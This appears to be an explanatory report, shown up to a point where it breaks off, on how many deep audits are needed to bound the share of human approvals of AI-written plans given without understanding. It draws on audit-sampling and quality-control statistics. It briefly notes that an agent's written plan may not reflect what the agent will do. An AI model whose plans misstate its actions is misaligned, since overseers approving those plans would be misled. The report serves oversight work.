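# How many deep audits it takes to bound the share of plan approvals given without understanding

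## What the rubber-stamping rate is and why approval records do not show it

The rubber-stamping rate is the share of approvals in a given period that came from people who did not understand what they were approving. It matters when an AI system writes a plan, such as one for a software migration or a large purchase, and a person must approve it before anyone carries it out. These approvals are easy to count, but an expert needs a long time to find out whether the person understood the plan, so an organisation can examine only a few approvals and has to infer the rest. Working out how many it must examine to set an upper limit on the rate is a sampling problem. Auditors of company accounts and inspectors of factory goods have dealt with similar problems for decades, and much of their method applies here.

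### Where people approve plans

Some proposals for safer AI separate planning from execution. Eric Drexler calls his version the open agency model. Generative models produce a range of plans on request, independent systems compare and criticise them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. He contrasts this with a single agent that plans and acts by itself, and whose plans may be unreadable and in effect secret. In an open agency, the plans are written out and people can read them, though Drexler adds "with caveats". He does not require a person to approve every plan, but a design that relies on human guidance needs some point at which people can refuse, and the written plan is a natural one.

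Some commercial AI agents already ask for a person's approval before acting. In a survey of how companies manage the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's Operator, which asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, and software from LangChain that lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. The agent pauses, presents information and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. According to the same survey, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, meaning that people who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny.

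An approver who does not understand a plan can stop a bad one only by luck. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Understanding the plan is also a limited safeguard. The paper cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, though it may not be. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent calls a tool. An organisation with no rubber-stamping would therefore still need other checks on execution.

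One known remedy is to audit a sample of the cases in which the human agreed with the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it alongside measures such as making reviewers form a judgement before they see the recommendation. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations that use people to check AI outputs to document a sampling method, a sample size and an acceptable tolerance. The ICO leaves the organisations to choose the figures.

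### Definitions and a worked case

An *approver* is a person whose consent the organisation requires before anyone carries out an AI-written plan. An *uncomprehended approval* is an approval from someone who did not, when giving it, understand the plan to a standard the organisation had already written down. The standard might require the approver to be able to name the systems the plan would change, the most likely way it could fail and how to undo it. Studying the plan later, or forgetting it, does not change whether the approval was uncomprehended.

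The *rubber-stamping rate*, *p*, is the share of all approvals in a defined period that were given without understanding the plan. A *deep audit* is a slow expert examination of one past approval that ends in a verdict on whether the approver understood the plan. The audit is a *failure* if the verdict is that the approver did not understand it, and *clean* otherwise.

The example throughout this report is an invented organisation. In one quarter, its 40 approvers each approved 50 AI-written plans, 2,000 in total. A deep audit of one plan takes an expert one day, so auditing all of them would take 2,000 expert days, or about nine years of one person's work at 220 working days a year.

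The organisation has set a *tolerable rate*, the highest rubber-stamping rate it will accept, before drawing any sample. The rate is 5%, or 100 of the 2,000 approvals given without understanding. It has also chosen 95% confidence. After the audits, it computes an *upper bound*, the highest rate still compatible with the results at that confidence. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with so few failures would turn up at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated use. It is not the probability that this quarter's rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on what the organisation believed beforehand.

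Confidence protects against a false all-clear. *Detection power* is the probability that a sampling plan raises the alarm when the true rate has a given value above the tolerable rate. It depends on that value, so a small sample may be almost certain to raise the alarm when half the approvals are given without understanding, yet still have a fair chance of missing a rate of 6%.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

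Suppose the approvers in the example also refused 40 plans, so the quarter's record shows 2,040 submissions and a 98% approval rate. Very different situations could produce that rate.

Perhaps the approvers read and understood every plan and refused exactly the 40 bad ones. Then *p* is zero. Or perhaps they approved 800 plans without reading them and properly examined the other 1,240, refusing the 40 bad ones they found there. The approval rate is still 98%, but 800 of the 2,000 approvals were given without understanding, so *p* is 40%. It is also possible that the approvers understood none of the plans and refused 40 for missing budget codes, in which case *p* is 100%.

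A little algebra shows where the trouble lies. Let *r* be the share of submitted plans that people approve without understanding, and *b* the share of bad plans among the rest. If approvers who understand a plan refuse it when it is bad and only then, the approval rate *a* is

*a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)

and the rubber-stamping rate is *p* = *r*/*a*. The record supplies *a*. It supplies neither *r* nor *b*, and one equation cannot fix two unknowns. A better planning system (lower *b*) and a less attentive staff (higher *r*) both push the approval rate up. An organisation could estimate *b* separately, by having experts assess the plans themselves, but it would then be paying for expert review anyway, and it would still be relying on the assumption that approvers who understand a plan never misjudge it.

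Refusals are somewhat more informative. The ICO's toolkit also asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with reasons, and a well-reasoned refusal is good evidence that the reviewer understood that plan. But the rubber-stamping rate covers only approved plans, and the same reviewer may have approved the next ten without reading them.

### What a signature proves

Auditors face a version of this problem with signed records. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 28596, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), gives the example of an office equipment retailer. Its staff are supposed to check that incoming goods match the order in quantity and quality, and to sign the delivery note to show they have done so. The auditor counts missing, unsigned or inappropriately signed notes as deviations and will tolerate a deviation rate of up to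 5%, at 80% confidence. Because earlier audits went well, the auditor starts with a random sample of only 32 deliveries, the first stage of a plan that can call for a second. All 32 notes are properly signed, so the auditor accepts that the deviation rate does not exceed 5% and classifies the control as effective.

This finding is sound for signatures. It holds for inspections of the goods only if staff who sign have also looked in the box, and the notes do not show whether they did, since a clerk who signs without looking leaves the same note as one who counts every item. The term "inappropriately signed" could in principle cover the careless clerk, but an auditor who has only the note cannot apply it.

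The same audit would be weaker still for AI-written plans. An auditor might draw 32 of the 2,000 approvals and check that each has an authorised approver's name, a date and a recorded "yes". If the software requires a recorded decision before it runs a plan, all 32 would pass, and so would all 2,000. The audit would pass every rubber stamp, so its result would be the same whether *p* were zero or 100%.

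Sampling more approval records does not show how many plans were approved without understanding. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, separates two sources of error. *Sampling risk* is the risk that testing a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than applying the same test to every item would, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Nonsampling risk* covers everything else, including the choice of a test that does not fit the purpose (in the wording that applies until 15 December 2026). The standard gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts on the company's books. However many letters the auditor sends, they cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded. Counting signatures to measure comprehension is also a test that does not fit its purpose. A deep audit replaces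 that test, and the number of deep audits then determines the sampling risk.

### Why asking the approvers does not settle it

Organisations can also be wrong about their own approvals in good faith. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a review of automated recruitment tools, reports that most employers believed their managers were making the hiring decisions with the software's support, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were deciding. In one case study, a manager trained to review every candidate's score concentrated on the candidates the software marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator classed those rejections as rubber-stamped. These were hiring decisions rather than plan approvals, but the records have the same defect, because they show a human click for every decision even though only some candidates got real consideration.

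The people involved do not reliably notice either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes faulty without any warning, and sometimes visibly broken. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while remaining highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. The study distinguishes how vigilant people feel, how active they are, and whether their checking could reveal a fault. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, some described long exchanges in which they mostly told an agent to fix whatever had not worked.

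This evidence is about finding faults in code, and a person can understand a plan and still overlook an error in it. Still, it counts against using confidence or activity as a direct measure of comprehension. Dissanayake and colleagues also note that someone who hardly touches the keyboard may be reading carefully. Reading time and similar traces may still be useful as a *screen*, an easily collected but fallible indicator of comprehension, once deep audits have shown how far to trust them.

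### The vocabulary of auditing and quality control

The methods for choosing a sample size come from two fields with their own names for the same quantities.

| Approval of AI-written plans | Financial auditing | Quality control |
|---|---|---|
| The quarter's 2,000 approvals | Population | Lot |
| Uncomprehended approval | Deviation | Nonconforming item |
| Rubber-stamping rate, *p* | Deviation rate | Proportion nonconforming |
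| Tolerable rate | Tolerable rate | Tolerance proportion |

The rubber-stamping rate can be treated as a proportion nonconforming only if the organisation's procedure requires approvers to understand the plan to the stated standard. For a company's internal controls, ISO defines the proportion nonconforming as the rate at which control events depart from the prescribed procedure. If the procedure requires only a signature, an approver who signs without understanding the plan still complies with it, so the approval does not count as nonconforming.

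Auditors also distinguish deviations from the damage they may cause. A payment without evidence of approval may still be proper, as the PCAOB points out, and deviations ordinarily outnumber the misstatements they cause in the accounts. Similarly, most uncomprehended approvals may be of good plans. If 5% of the 2,000 approvals were uncomprehended and, independently, 2% of the approved plans were bad, about two approvals in the quarter would be both uncomprehended and of bad plans. Whether two is acceptable depends on what the plans can do, and should be decided when choosing the tolerable rate.

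### Detecting, bounding and estimating

The number of deep audits needed depends on which of three things an organisation wants to learn. The figures below apply when every verdict is correct and the auditor draws approvals at random.

Detecting a serious problem takes the fewest audits. If the true rate were 20%, 14 deep audits would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. One failure shows that rubber-stamping happens, but not that the rate is above 5%, since even at a rate of 4%, a sample of 14 would include a failure more than 40% of the time. Fourteen clean audits are weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 19%.

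To *bound* the rate is to show that it is no higher than some figure. An organisation must do this to state that its approvals meet the tolerable rate. The PCAOB gives an example that matches the invented case. If the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no deviations among 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high. So a bound at 5% takes roughly four times as many audits as detecting a rate of 20%, and none of those audits can find a deviation.

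To *estimate* the rate is to give an approximate value with a margin on both sides. A manager needs this to tell whether training has reduced rubber-stamping since last quarter, or whether one department is worse than another. It usually takes the most audits of the three. If the true rate is near 20%, estimating it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 220 deep audits in a quarter of 2,000 approvals.

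A single sample gives both an estimate and an upper bound, and people easily confuse them. Suppose 60 deep audits find one failure. The best estimate of the rubber-stamping rate is one in 60, or 1.7%, which is well under the tolerable rate. But the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 7.7%, which is over the tolerable rate, so the organisation cannot yet claim to have met it.

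## How many audits bound the rate when every verdict is correct

An organisation needs at least 59 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that the rubber-stamping rate is below 5%, one fewer than the 60 in the PCAOB's example. A short calculation gives this minimum, as well as the number for any other limit or confidence level. It again assumes random selection and correct verdicts. Real deep audits produce some wrong verdicts, and the next section works out their effect.

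### When every audit is clean

If the rubber-stamping rate is *p*, an approval drawn at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of producing a clean audit. In a very large set of approvals, taking one out barely changes the mix of those that remain, so the probability that *n* audits in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The organisation wants a run long enough that, at the tolerable rate, it would happen no more than 5% of the time. It therefore needs the smallest *n* for which

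(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − confidence.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − *p*).

The inequality reverses because log(1 − *p*) is negative. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the organisation needs 59 audits. If the true rate were exactly 5%, 59 clean audits in a row would occur 4.8% of the time, and less often at any higher rate.

Food inspectors use the same formula. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) derives it step by step in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, where the aim is to find at least one violation if a given share of the products are in breach. The formula gives these numbers of clean audits:

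| Rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of audits. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% has a smaller effect, adding 31 audits at the 5% limit, or about 50% more. Very high confidence still takes many audits. At 99.97%, the highest level that FSIS tabulates, a 5% limit takes 158 clean results.

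Published tables sometimes differ from these figures by one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), in its *Financial Audit Manual*, lists a sample size of 58 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence in a large population. Fifty-eight clean items give 94.9% confidence, which rounds to 95%.

### The rule of three

For rough work, the table can be replaced by a shortcut: at 95% confidence, the upper bound after *n* clean audits is about 3/*n*. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Sixty clean audits give 5%, against an exact bound of 4.9%, and 300 give 1%. The shortcut is less accurate for small samples. After 14 clean audits it gives 21%, where the exact bound is 19%.

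In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. They had noticed surgeons reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole procedures, and wanted them to report the highest rate the record could not rule out. They credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician James Hanley. For other confidence levels, only the numerator changes, to 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula with an adjustable confidence level for small early trials, where 95% may not be the right choice.

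The upper bound depends heavily on the number of audits. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators tell companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials, which can assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has. Ranking the organisation's departments by upper bound would create the same problem. A department with 10 clean audits has a bound of 26% and one with 100 has a bound of 3%, but those results are no evidence that the first department's approvers are worse.

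*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule is pessimistic and that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose the 2,000 approvals came from four departments with 500 each, and 59 audits in each department were all clean. Each department's bound would be about 5%, and so would the average of the four. But together the 236 clean audits, spread evenly over the organisation, put the overall rate below 1.3%. The organisation should therefore pool the audits before calculating the bound.

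### Small sets of approvals

The formula (1 − *p*)^*n* treats the number of approvals as infinite. In a real quarter the number is finite, so each clean audit removes one understood approval, and any approvals given without understanding make up a slightly larger share of the rest. The next audit is then a little more likely to find one, so the auditor needs fewer audits than the formula gives.

Take a set of 100 approvals of which five are uncomprehended. If the auditor examines 45, all the audits are clean only if all five uncomprehended approvals happen to lie among the 55 left over. The probability of that is

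55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 = 4.6%.

With 44 audits the same calculation gives 5.1%, so 45 is the minimum. In general, if *A* of *N* approvals were given without understanding, the probability that all *n* audits are clean is C(*N* − *A*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the hypergeometric formula.

The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty body that sets standards for keeping pests out of traded plants, publishes the results in *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016). To rule out a 5% rate at 95% confidence, an inspector needs 45 clean items from a consignment of 100, 51 from 200, 56 from 500, 58 from 2,000, and 59 from 5,000 or more. The organisation in the example can therefore save one audit by using the exact formula. The saving is larger for stricter limits, which need larger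 samples. Ruling out 1% in a set of 2,000 takes 277 clean audits instead of 299.

Auditing a fixed percentage of approvals gives protection that varies enormously with the number of approvals, as IPPC warns. Under a 3% rule, a department with 2,000 approvals would do 60 audits, which is enough for the 5% limit. A department with 100 approvals would do only three, and if five of its approvals were given without understanding, those audits would miss all five 86% of the time. With 20,000 approvals, the rule would mean 600 audits, about ten times as many as the limit requires.

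Because small sets save few audits, drawing a separate conclusion about each approver takes many more audits in total. For one approver's 50 approvals, the IPPC table gives 39 audits (5% of 50 is 2.5, which the table rounds down to two items). Auditing all 40 approvers this way would take 1,560 audits, more than 75% of the quarter's approvals, whereas 58 are enough for a conclusion about the whole organisation. However, an organisation that passes may still have a few approvers who understand very little of what they approve.

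No sample can show that rubber-stamping never happens. If exactly one of the 2,000 approvals was given without understanding, the auditor would have to examine 1,900 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. IPPC similarly notes that a consignment may still contain pests even if it passes a plan that allows none in the sample.

### Why trouble is easier to prove than its absence

If half of all approvals were given without understanding, five deep audits would find at least one failure 97% of the time, because the chance of five clean audits in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If all five audits were failures, the organisation could conclude at 95% confidence that the rate was above about 55%, since at any lower rate five failures in five would happen less than 5% of the time. Even two failures in five would show that the rate is above 5%, because at a true rate of 5%, five audits would find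 two or more failures only about 2% of the time.

An organisation with a serious problem can learn of it in a week, while one with no problem needs 59 days of expert work to show that its rate is under 5%. This is because a failed audit is stronger evidence than a clean one. A failure is ten times as likely at a rate of 50% as at a rate of 5%, so two or three failures are enough to distinguish the two rates well. A clean audit is certain at a rate of zero and 95% likely at a rate of 5%, so the auditor needs dozens of them to tell those rates apart.

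A sample can also fail to show which side of the limit the rate is on. With 59 audits, no failures puts the rate below 5%, and seven or more put it above 5%. One to six failures are compatible with a rate on either side, and an organisation with a rate of 1.7% would average one failure in 59 audits. Anyone reporting that such a sample "failed" should therefore say that the organisation has not shown its rate to be acceptable, rather than that the rate is unacceptable.

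### Allowing for some failures

The 59-audit plan allows no failures, so an organisation can fail it even when its rate is well within the limit. If 1% of approvals were given without understanding, a fifth of the rate the organisation tolerates, all 59 audits would be clean only 55% of the time, and the organisation would fail the other 45%.

A plan can allow for this by having an *acceptance number*, the largest number of failures with which the set of approvals still passes. The plan then needs a larger sample to give the same protection. If the acceptance number is *c*, the auditor needs the smallest sample size *n* for which a set with a 5% failure rate would produce *c* or fewer failures at most 5% of the time. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) guide *Audit sampling* (1983) lists these sizes as 59, 93, 124, 153 and 181 for acceptance numbers from 0 to 4,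 so each permitted failure adds about 30 audits.

The permitted share of failures is well below 5% in all of these plans. One failure in 93 is 1.1%, and four in 181 is 2.2%. The gap below 5% allows for the chance that a bad set of approvals produces an unusually good sample, and it narrows as the sample grows.

Any such plan has a curve, which quality engineers call its *operating characteristic*, showing the probability that a set of approvals passes at each possible true rate. An ideal plan would pass every set with a rate under 5% and fail every set with a rate over 5%, but only an audit of every approval could achieve that. Under the 59-audit plan, the probability of passing falls from 100% at a rate of zero to 74% at 0.5%, 55% at 1%, 30% at 2% and 5% at the 5% limit. The 153-audit plan, which permits three failures, passes sets with low rates more often. Its probability of passing is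 99% at a rate of 0.5% and 93% at 1%, then drops steeply to the same 5% at the limit.

| Acceptance number | Audits | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% | 32% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 70% | 37% |

These probabilities are for a large set, and for 2,000 approvals they change by about one percentage point at most. All five plans give the same protection at the limit, because a set with a 5% rate passes each of them no more than 5% of the time. The extra 94 audits in the 153-audit plan make the organisation more likely to pass when its approvers are doing well. At a true rate of 3%, even 181 audits will usually end in a fail. An organisation at that rate would need several hundred audits to show reliably that it is under 5%, and might do better to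 spend the time on lowering the rate.

Failures deserve attention even when their total is within the acceptance number. GAO tells auditors to investigate the nature and cause of any deviation they find. Three failures might, for example, all involve the same approver or the same kind of plan.

### The two risks

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, two engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out much of this theory in the 1920s for inspecting telephone equipment. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they distinguished the *consumer's risk*, the chance that a bad lot passes, from the *producer's risk*, the chance that a good lot fails. They fixed the consumer's risk first, then chose the plan that met it with the least inspection on average for lots of the usual quality, counting the full inspection of any lot that failed.

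When people approve AI-written plans, the consumers are those who rely on the approvals, such as customers whose data a migration might destroy. Their risk is that a set of approvals with too much rubber-stamping passes. The producers are the approvers. Their risk is that they fail even though their rate is acceptable, and they may then face retraining, slower procedures or the loss of their authority to approve. The confidence level limits only the consumers' risk. With the 59-audit plan, that risk is at most 5% for any rate at or above the limit, while the approvers' risk is 45% at a true rate of 1%.

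The AICPA guide calls these the risks of *overreliance* and *underreliance* on a company's internal controls. Its discussion deals mainly with overreliance, because an auditor who wrongly distrusts a control will check the accounts more, so the audit takes longer but still reaches a sound result. The PCAOB standard also classes underreliance as a matter of efficiency.

That reasoning applies only partly here. If the organisation responds to a failed sample by having experts review the plans directly, a false alarm does mean extra work. If it responds by penalising the approvers, a false alarm is unjust to them, and they may also learn to put effort into looking attentive. An organisation that intends to penalise approvers therefore has more reason to audit a larger sample.

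### How auditors' tables handle the two risks

An auditor who uses the AICPA tables chooses the acceptable risk of overreliance (100% minus the confidence level), the tolerable rate, and the *expected rate*. The expected rate is the auditor's guess at the true rate, based on information such as last year's results. The tolerable rate and the acceptable risk protect those who rely on the control. The expected rate gives some protection to the people who operate it, because a higher expected rate leads to a larger sample with a higher acceptance number.

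For a 5% tolerable rate and a 5% risk, an expected rate of zero requires a sample of 59 items with no permitted deviations. An expected rate of 1% requires 93 items with one permitted deviation, and 2% requires 181 with four. The sample size rises quickly as the expected rate approaches the tolerable one. The guide gives 234 items for an expected rate of 2.5% and 361 for 3%, but only as illustrations. Its main table replaces such sizes with an asterisk, which means they are too large to be worth the cost for most audits. If the auditor expects the true rate to be above the tolerable rate, the guide generally advises against testing the control. An organisation that already suspects that a fifth of its approvals are given without understanding should not spend 59 days trying to prove the rate is under 5%.

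The tables do not show how likely a good set of approvals is to pass. If the true rate is 1%, as the auditor expected, the 93-item sample passes 76% of the time. If the expected and true rates are both 2%, the 181-item sample passes 70% of the time. An organisation that wants its approvers to have at least a 90% chance of passing at a true rate of 1% has to calculate that separately, and among the plans above it would need the one with 153 audits. Zipf and Valliant, in *Sample sizes for an attribute sample in an audit*, describe a free function for the statistical software R that finds the sample size for any acceptance number, in both large and small populations.

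For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the national offices of six international audit firms. When testing controls, the firms that gave figures typically planned for no deviations, which gives the smallest sample for a given confidence level and tolerable rate. They typically used confidence levels of 90% to 95% and, in most cases, tolerable rates of 5% to 10%. Those choices imply samples of 22 to 59 items.

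Copying the lower end of that range for deep audits would be a mistake. In an audit of company accounts, the test of a control is only one source of evidence, because auditors also observe the staff, trace transactions through the system and check the balances directly. GAO gives this as its reason for generally using 90% confidence for such tests, which lowers the number of clean items needed at a 5% limit to 45. For legal compliance, where it often reports the test result itself, GAO uses 80% confidence and 32 items if the relevant controls seem effective, and 95% and 58 items if they do not. In most organisations the deep audits will be the only direct evidence of whether approvers understood the plans, which is a reason to use 95%.

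The 5% limit is ordinary by accountants' standards. The AICPA guide's illustrative tolerable rates are 2% to 7% for a control on which the auditor will rely substantially, 6% to 12% for moderate reliance and 11% to 20% for little reliance. An organisation that has experts independently check every dangerous plan relies less on its approvers and could defend a limit of 10%, for which 29 clean audits are enough. If approval is the only safeguard against a bad plan, even 5% may be too lenient.

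Auditors must also decide how to count items they cannot examine, such as an approval whose approver has left the company or refuses to take part in a deep audit. Under GAO's rules, an item counts as a deviation if the auditor can apply neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative. Replacing the approval with a more convenient one would bias the sample if the people who are hard to reach are also the ones who did not read the plans. Under the 59-audit plan, a single missing approver fails the set, which is another practical reason for an acceptance number above zero.

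### Adding audits after a failure

GAO forbids auditors from using its tables to move to a larger sample after failing a smaller one. An organisation that finds one failure in 59 audits therefore cannot do 34 more and declare a pass if they are all clean, even though the table allows one failure in 93. The sizes are correct for an auditor who commits to one of them in advance, and an organisation that moves to the next size whenever it fails gives itself several chances to pass.

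A set of approvals with a true rate of 5% passes the 59-audit plan 4.8% of the time. Allowing one extension to 93 audits raises this to 7.5%. If the organisation keeps extending, to 124, 153 and finally 181 audits, the set passes about 12% of the time, so the true confidence is about 88%. Firms still differ on whether to extend a sample. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, two of the six firms said their auditors could double a sample after a deviation and accept the control if they found no more, while another said it typically did not extend samples because further deviations were likely. Plans that fix the stages in advance can allow for the repeated chances to pass, and a later section covers them.

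### When a single exception counts as a violation

Some auditors do not use acceptance numbers. In *Attribute Sampling* (2011), the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD OIG) tells auditors who test compliance that a single exception indicates noncompliance. They must report every exception, but they judge its seriousness separately and need not extend the sample. For a 5% tolerable rate, the minimum sample is 65 items at 95% confidence and 50 at 90%. For a 10% rate, the minimums are 35 and 25.

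This looks like the 59-audit plan with a few items added, and a clean sample supports the same conclusion. But under the inspector general's rule each exception is a breach, whatever the rate, while under the 59-audit plan a failure is evidence about the rate. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 65 contains at least one exception 48% of the time, and a sample of 300 contains one 95% of the time, so more auditing makes a finding of noncompliance nearly certain under the single-exception rule. An auditor bounding the rate at 5% could accept up to eight failures in 300, and at a true rate of 1% the set would pass more than 99% of the time.

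The right approach depends on the approvers' duty. If a law or contract requires a person to understand each plan before approving it, every approval given without understanding breaches that duty, and the organisation should report each one it finds. An organisation that has set a tolerable rate of 5% accepts some of these approvals and needs to know how many there are. It can also correct every case it finds and use the count to bound the rate.

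HUD OIG has a separate, much weaker rule for small populations: auditors should generally examine at least 10 items from a population of 50 to 99. If 10 audits of one approver's 50 approvals were all clean, we could say with 95% confidence only that no more than 11 of the 50 (22%) were given without understanding. Ten audits per approver may be a sensible check for serious problems, but they cannot show that any one approver meets a 5% limit.

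### The exact bound for any number of failures

Acceptance numbers give a pass or a fail. An organisation usually also wants to know what rate its results do support, especially after a fail. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1934. The upper bound after *k* failures in *n* audits is the value of *p* for which

∑ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 1 − confidence,

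where the sum runs over *i* from 0 to *k*. The left-hand side is the probability of getting *k* or fewer failures at a true rate of *p*. It falls as *p* rises, so there is exactly one solution. With no failures the sum has a single term, (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the method reduces to the all-clean rule.

This is where the 7.7% bound for one failure in 60 audits comes from. At that rate, a sample of 60 has no failures 0.8% of the time and exactly one 4.1% of the time, which together make 4.9%, just under the permitted 5%. Nobody needs to solve the equation by hand, because spreadsheets and statistical software do it and auditors have printed tables. The textbook publisher McGraw Hill reproduces the AICPA's table, which includes these upper bounds at 95% confidence:

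| Audits | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures | 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

The method is slightly cautious. Failures come in whole numbers, so the probability can rarely be exactly 5%, and the true confidence is usually a little above the stated level. The method is somewhat more cautious for a set of 2,000 approvals, because the table assumes a large population.

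A failed sample can still support a weaker claim. GAO formally allows this for financial controls. If an auditor planned to rely heavily on a control and finds one deviation in 45 items, the control misses the 5% limit but meets a second limit of 10%, and the auditor may continue with moderate reliance. Similarly, an organisation with one failure in 60 can report that its rate is below 7.7% and add other checks on the plans until it has better evidence. It should not claim that its tolerable rate was 8% from the start.

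Software often returns a different number from the table because many programs calculate a two-sided interval by default. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound. For one failure in 60 audits, it is 8.9% instead of 7.7%. For 59 clean audits it is 6.1%, so they appear to miss the 5% limit. An organisation that needs only an upper bound can request a one-sided 95% bound or, equivalently, use the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

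### Estimating the rate

The AICPA guide leaves out sampling to produce an original estimate, because auditors usually want to confirm that a figure is acceptable rather than to measure it. For a large set of approvals and a rate that is not close to zero, the usual formula for such an estimate at 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *d* is the margin on each side. To estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes 323 deep audits. In a set of 2,000 the correction for finite size brings this down to 278. Greater precision is expensive, because halving the margin quadruples the number in a large set. A margin of 2.5 points would take 1,291 audits, or 785 of the 2,000.

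The organisation has to guess the rate before it can use the formula. If it has no idea, it can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 385 audits for a large set. The formula is unreliable for rates near zero. For 60 clean audits, it gives an estimate of zero with a margin of zero, which would mean that every approver certainly understood every plan. The exact method gives an upper bound of 4.9% for the same audits.

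## How a deep audit reaches its verdict and what its errors cost

A deep audit can clear an approver who did not understand the plan, or fail one who did. Both errors change the number of audits an organisation needs. If audits miss one in five approvals given without understanding, an organisation needs 74 clean audits instead of 59 to bound the rate of such approvals at 5%. If audits fail one in 20 approvers who understood the plan, almost no organisation can get 59 clean audits, however careful its approvers are.

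### One audit, step by step

Suppose an approver has agreed to an AI-written plan for moving customer records to a new database. Under the plan, software copies the records over a weekend, checks that both databases hold the same number of records, switches the website to the new database and deletes the old one 48 hours later.

The audit starts when a random draw picks an approval. The approver knows that audits happen but gets no warning of this one, because anyone with a day's notice would read the plan again. Similarly, in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) told 35 programmers that the experiment concerned code quality and efficiency, and mentioned the comprehension test only after the programming was finished.

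The auditor then restores the exact version of the plan the approver saw, any summary above it and the attachments they could have opened. The auditor leaves later events out of the file. If the migration later lost some orders, an assessor who knew this might expect the approver to have foreseen it.

Next, the approver answers questions. They explain in their own words what the plan does and why the steps come in that order. They predict what the plan would do if a stated condition changed, for example if the two record counts differed on Sunday night. They also name the steps that nobody can undo, here deleting the old database, and the most likely ways for the plan to fail, such as losing orders that customers place during the copying.

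Two assessors score the answers separately, using a key and a pass mark that the organisation fixed before the interview. The key might give four points for the explanation and two for each of the other three parts. The pass mark might be seven out of ten, and nobody would pass without naming the deletion. If the assessors reach different verdicts, a third decides. In the example, all of this takes one expert day.

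Medical researchers use a much shorter interview of this kind to check that people understand a study before they join it. Xu, Fields and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants*, describe the UBACC, a set of ten questions worth up to two points each, with a pass mark of 14.5 out of 20. In the trial protocol *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, investigators write out which UBACC answers earn zero, one or two points before they recruit anyone. *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (2007) introduced the UBACC, which usually takes less than five minutes, as a way to pick out people who need a fuller assessment. A deep audit is closer to that fuller assessment.

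### Why the approver has to explain the plan

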